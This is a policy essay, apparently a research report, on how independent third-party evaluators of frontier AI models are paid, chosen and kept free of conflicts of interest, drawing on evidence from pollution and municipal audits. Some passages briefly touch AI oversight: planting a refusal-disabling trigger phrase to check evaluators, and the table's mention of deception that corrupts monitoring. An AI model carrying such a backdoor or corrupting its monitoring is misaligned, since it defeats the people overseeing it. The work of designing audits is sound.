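| Rival companies | Disclosure of a competitor's stake in the evaluator | Control of the evaluator by a competitor, which the standard doesn't expressly forbid | Two American heart associations count ties to makers of competing products |
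| Relatives | Direct equity held by a spouse, partner or dependant | Other relatives, friends and colleagues | METR's policy considers whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in the assessment |

Bak-Coleman adds that the forum's standard lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. Transluce partly addresses this by publishing how much of its income comes from developers' employees, but its definition doesn't cover donors who invest in AI companies without working for one.

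The strongest real examples concern jobs. A METR staff member was in job talks with Anthropic during the November assessment but did not work there, so METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. The checklist did not require METR to disclose the talks, which is a gap, but METR disclosed them anyway.

Another METR staff member had worked at OpenAI and is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's checklist does not list the earlier job. A co-author of Transluce's report on how models respond to mental health problems, which included GPT-4o, had consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card. Both people's histories were public, but a reader would have had to look them up. Neither example shows that the history affected a finding.

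Transluce's own policy has the same weakness as AEF-1. It bars anyone who works for a developer from evaluating that developer's models, but its minimum rule doesn't cover someone who left the developer last month and sold their shares.

Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire as an example of a testing firm in which a rival of the tested developer has a stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the work. It is unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, though a small shareholder usually has little. Anthropic would gain if OpenAI looked unsafe, so any bias would be against the developer being tested rather than, as is usual, in its favor.

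Donations raise the same concern. Transluce is about to assess OpenAI, and in 2025 it received far more from Anthropic employees than from OpenAI employees. Its policy requires it to report funding from a developer's immediate competitors and their employees alongside its findings, so the pilot's report should disclose the donations from Anthropic employees.

Excluding everyone with a tie to a rival would rule out many qualified testers in such a small field. Suppose 100 people are qualified to test a frontier model, and 40 of them have worked for one of four developers in the past four years, ten for each. A rule against testing a former employer's models would exclude ten people from each evaluation. If the rule also covered competitors' models, it would exclude all 40.

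The heart associations' procedure, which Bak-Coleman cites, is a useful compromise. A panel member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations that the tie affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former developer employee help design the attacks, while people without such ties score the results and write the conclusions. The evaluator would still benefit from the former employee's expertise while removing most of that person's discretion over the findings.

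In AEF-1's defence, clause 2.4 already covers potential conflicts in general, so a scrupulous evaluator would disclose a job offer or a sister's shares without a specific question. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific item in the checklist would catch them. But people with a conflict are often poor judges of whether it matters, and a direct question leaves them less room to decide that it doesn't. Adding questions about the previous four years and about current job talks would take a few lines.

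People involved in the forum have had only days to respond to these criticisms, some of which would be easy to accept.

### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how. A signatory must bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators unless its model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, or it searched for suitable evaluators early enough and found none.

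The code therefore depends on what "independent" means. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its views may change.

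If any fee counted as financial influence, no commissioned evaluation would qualify. A score allows for degrees of influence, but the result depends on what is measured. A $300,000 fee for a test is 30 per cent of the income of an evaluator that earns $1 million a year, but 0.03 per cent for a consulting firm that earns $1 billion. A score based only on the fee's share of income would favour the consulting firm, even if it earned another $100 million by helping clients use the developer's models. The AI Office would need to count all income tied to the developer.

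Strict criteria could also lead to fewer independent evaluations. If few evaluators qualify, more developers will be able to say truthfully that they searched and found nobody, and the code would then let them go without one. If there is a shortage, it would be better to accept an evaluator with a modest conflict, disclose the conflict, and have someone else check the scoring.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them. The law applies to every developer of that size, so a company can't avoid an audit the way drug companies could avoid *JAMA*'s rule by choosing a more accommodating journal. But the developer still commissions the auditor, so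 it can look for a lenient one among those that qualify. A compliance audit also checks whether a company has met its obligations, so a company could pass even if its model was poorly tested.

In September 2026, companies signed a voluntary federal agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards, and an auditor hired in December may have to renegotiate its access in February.

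OpenAI says its embedded assessments are a way to meet its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible. If the other companies do the same with evaluators they already know, the Accord may increase outside scrutiny without making the evaluators more independent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that regulators make companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator.

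## What happens when the developer no longer chooses and pays the tester?

Disclosure and independence rules mostly leave the developer in charge of hiring the tester. The best experiment on taking that power away from an inspected company was done with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm, which measures air and water pollution on three visits. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories, auditors and the state's pollution regulator all considered the results unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper set of measurements at a textile plant,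 the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

The researchers and the regulator randomly chose 233 of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy in the rechecks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

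The colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of these factories as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit.

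The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Differences between auditors can't explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with only 14 per cent in the rechecks.

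Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison factories. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28 per cent cut. The difference is partly due to a few very dirty comparison factories, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

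The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so moderate polluters had less to fear from an honest report. AI developers may also have little to fear, since the Belfer Center found that they seldom respond publicly to bad findings. Honest testing might therefore improve model safety less than honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat.

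### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the changes together because 473 factories were too few to test each change separately. Some changes would probably have failed alone. Without rechecks, an auditor could collect a higher fee and still invent readings. With random assignment alone, a factory could still bribe whichever auditor it got. And if factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with rechecks.

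Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

The old system had protections that resemble some current proposals for AI. Auditors needed a licence, which the regulator renewed every two years and could withdraw for false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. False reporting was still widespread while factories chose and paid the auditors, though the regulator had barely enforced the rules.

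Gujarat adopted only part of the reform. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator approved the changes in 2012, but they needed a court's agreement and took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee. By 2019 the on-site rechecks had not begun, and officials were examining the reports instead, so the 80 per cent reduction may not apply to the state-wide scheme. India has since written random assignment into national rules, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports.

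Italy introduced random assignment without the other changes made in Gujarat. In 2011 it stopped letting mayors choose the auditors who oversee town budgets and began drawing them at random. Towns switched when their auditors' terms ended, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that had switched with towns still waiting. Debt repayments rose by 9 per cent and net budget surpluses by 8 per cent. Before the reform, 31 per cent of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57 per cent were reappointed for a second term. Both figures then fell to about 1 per cent or less. The improvement came mainly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away, which suggests that social ties had mattered as well as money.

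The Italian study measured towns' finances, not the accuracy of audit reports, and the reform also changed how much experience auditors needed. But it suggests that assigning auditors can help even without a bonus for accuracy.

South Korea lets companies choose their auditors for six years, after which the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim found that this rule was associated with better financial reporting, measured by how much companies smoothed their earnings. The rule may also have raised audit fees. Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years* cites a survey in which the average fee for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million a few years later. New standards for audit hours also pushed fees up, but companies complained that they had to pay whatever the appointed firm demanded.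 Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing the fee in advance.

### Could the same system work for AI?

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that organisations dedicated to testing the safety of frontier models employed only a few hundred people in total. If only three evaluators can test a model for biological risks, a developer can get on good terms with all of them before the draw. Leniency would not win an evaluator more assignments, because the draw does not depend on its findings, but it might win consulting work or jobs for its staff. Evaluators in the pool would therefore have to give up other business with the developers they might be asked to test.

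Developers would also have to let in whichever evaluator they drew. Gujarat could close a factory that failed to submit an audit, while an AI developer can usually refuse to let an evaluator in. If one of five evaluators is lenient, a developer that must accept the first name drawn has a 20 per cent chance of getting it. A developer that can reject two names without giving a reason can raise that chance to 60 per cent. Developers should be able to object to an evaluator that poses a security risk or has ties to a rival, but someone else should decide whether the objection is fair.

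Rechecks would be harder to copy in AI testing. The colleges could return to the same pipe or chimney, typically within ten days, and measure the same chemical. A second AI evaluator could rerun some of the first one's tests on a stored copy of the model, but it would have no measurement to repeat when checking a judgement that the model's overall risk is low.

Rechecks of AI tests would also have to be more frequent. If an auditor falsifies ten audits and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of a recheck, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one gets rechecked. For an evaluator that does only three tests a year and falsifies all three, the chance is 49 per cent. Raising it to 89 per cent would mean rechecking about half of all tests.

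Duflo and colleagues mention that inspectors can also be checked by secretly changing something and seeing whether they report it. In AI, the body that assigns evaluators could occasionally send them a model with a planted fault, such as a phrase that switches off its refusals. Suppose a good evaluator reports 90 per cent of such faults and a lenient or careless one reports 60 per cent. If evaluators must report at least nine out of ten planted faults to stay in the pool, the good one will pass about 74 per cent of the time and the other about 5 per cent. Ten disguised tests would be expensive, and the models would have to look real. But the body would know what the evaluator should find, which it usually doesn't in ordinary testing.

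### Who would collect the money and choose the evaluator?

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives to payment by the developer but recommends none of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work. It calls for progress by the end of 2026. Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding, but it is paying Accenture directly for now.

In an industry-funded pool, developers pay into a fund that chooses and pays the evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a basic evaluation costs $300,000 to $600,000. Money is therefore not the main obstacle, since even $10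 million would pay for at least 16 basic evaluations.

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, and evaluators to rotate after a set period. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money. But if contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes a report can threaten to stop contributing, which would put pressure on the fund's managers instead of the evaluator. A compulsory levy would largely prevent this.

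The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system closer to Gujarat's, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, with fees from companies that opt in. Because joining is voluntary, the developers that most need an independent test could stay out. Governments could give them a reason to join by buying AI only from companies that take part. The Federation also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, a risk its own clearinghouse would also face.

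Government institutes can test models with public money and their own staff. The UK's institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year at the start of 2026, while the US institute had far less. An institute does not depend on developers for income, but where testing is voluntary, it still depends on them for access to their models. It may also reintroduce a conflict of interest by hiring a contractor. For example, Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers, announced that the US institute had chosen it as its first independent model evaluator. Meta later bought nearly half of Scale AI.

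Under other proposals, governments would license private verifiers, which would compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. A failed California bill would have given certified developers stronger legal protection.

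Under these plans, the developer would typically choose and pay a private verifier. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than any government agency and that competition will keep their standards up to date. But Gujarat's old system also had licensed private auditors that competed for the business of the companies they inspected. The bond-rating evidence raises the same concern, since S&P's ratings rose after it began charging issuers. A licensing body could do better than Gujarat's regulator if it rechecked verifiers' work and withdrew licences, but it would be working against the verifiers' commercial interests.

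AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that must pay for the damage has a reason to find out how dangerous a model is and can charge a careless developer more. This has a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into TÜV, a group of inspection companies.

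Boilers explode often enough for insurers to learn from their losses, and each explosion does limited damage. An AI catastrophe could cost more than an insurer has. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays out at most $2 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $20 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the accident. Insurers also compete for customers, so a developer could choose the one with the least demanding inspections. Insurance therefore looks more promising for frequent, moderate harms than for the catastrophes that many safety tests cover.

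| Arrangement | Who collects the money | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sees the full report | What could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded pool | A non-profit fund, from developers | The fund | The plan leaves this open | Developers that threaten to stop contributing |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, from developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse would need to, if it is to check auditors' work | Politicians; developers that can stay out |
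| Government institute | The government, from taxpayers | The institute, if it doesn't do the test itself | The institute | Budget cuts; the need for developers' cooperation |
| Licensed private verifier | The verifier, from the developer | Usually the developer | The verifier; the FRONTIER Act also provides for reports to federal overseers | Competition for developers' business |
| Liability insurer | The insurer, through premiums | Usually the insurer | The insurer | Competition for customers; a limit on what it would have to pay |

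### What independent money can't buy

An evaluator with no tie to the developer may still see too little to reach a reliable conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through an interface; a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
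| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training records, internal safety arguments, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models from the inside, detailed computing records, any decision or process | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware, sites at short notice, records that reveal tampering | Entirely new methods of evasion |

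AAL-3 is the first level at which someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. It also requires detailed records of how the company uses its computing power, so that auditors can detect whether it has trained a large model without telling them. An oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

If a pool paid for a three-week test at AAL-1, the evaluator would not depend on the company for its fee, but it would still take most of what the company said on trust. It could honestly report that one model looked safe without knowing that the company was using a more dangerous one internally. Embedded evaluators see more, but at OpenAI the company still decides how much they see. An AAL-3 auditor would have the authority to look anywhere.

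*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that AAL-3 audits will be possible by early 2027 at best and AAL-4 audits by late 2027, both only with substantial investment. Independent payment doesn't have to wait for those levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on the company's word, so a lenient auditor can help a client simply by not asking awkward questions. Lower-level audits are also the cheapest for a pool to fund.

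### Skill, secrecy and public money

An evaluator drawn at random may not know enough to test the model. Limiting the pool to evaluators qualified in the relevant field could reduce this risk, though some fields might have only two. The Italian evidence is mixed. In small towns, newcomers to municipal auditing produced most of the improvement, but they had as much general accounting experience as the existing auditors. Vannutelli also found larger effects where auditors had more expertise, and suggests a possible trade-off between avoiding bias and having good information.

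Longer assignments would help. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business. An AI evaluator could stay with one developer for two or three years, test several of its models, and then move to another. Developers would worry that the evaluator would take their secrets to a rival, so the evaluator might have to leave sensitive material on the first developer's machines and wait before starting the next assignment.

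A public body can also lose its funding or its powers. On-site rechecks never started in Gujarat, and 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money and the influence of existing auditors may explain why. In 2019, large towns in Italy won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committees. An AI clearinghouse would face richer and better-organised opponents than those in Gujarat or Italy.

Fees from industry can protect a public body from budget cuts, but they also tie it to the industry. The FDA has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since a 1992 law, and in recent years fees have paid for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. This is still very different from a developer hiring an evaluator, because a drug company can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator and owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. However, Congress has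 to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, including deadlines for reviewing drugs.

The evidence on the effects of these fees is mixed. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (US General Accounting Office, 2002) found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons changed little, from 3.1 per cent of those approved in the eight years up to 1992 to 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

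*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) reported a more worrying result. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, it suggests that the deadlines did more harm than the source of the money. However, none of these studies can fully separate the two effects, because the fees and the deadlines were introduced together. An AI testing body could make the same mistake if it accepted industry fees in return for a promise to finish every test within, say, two weeks.
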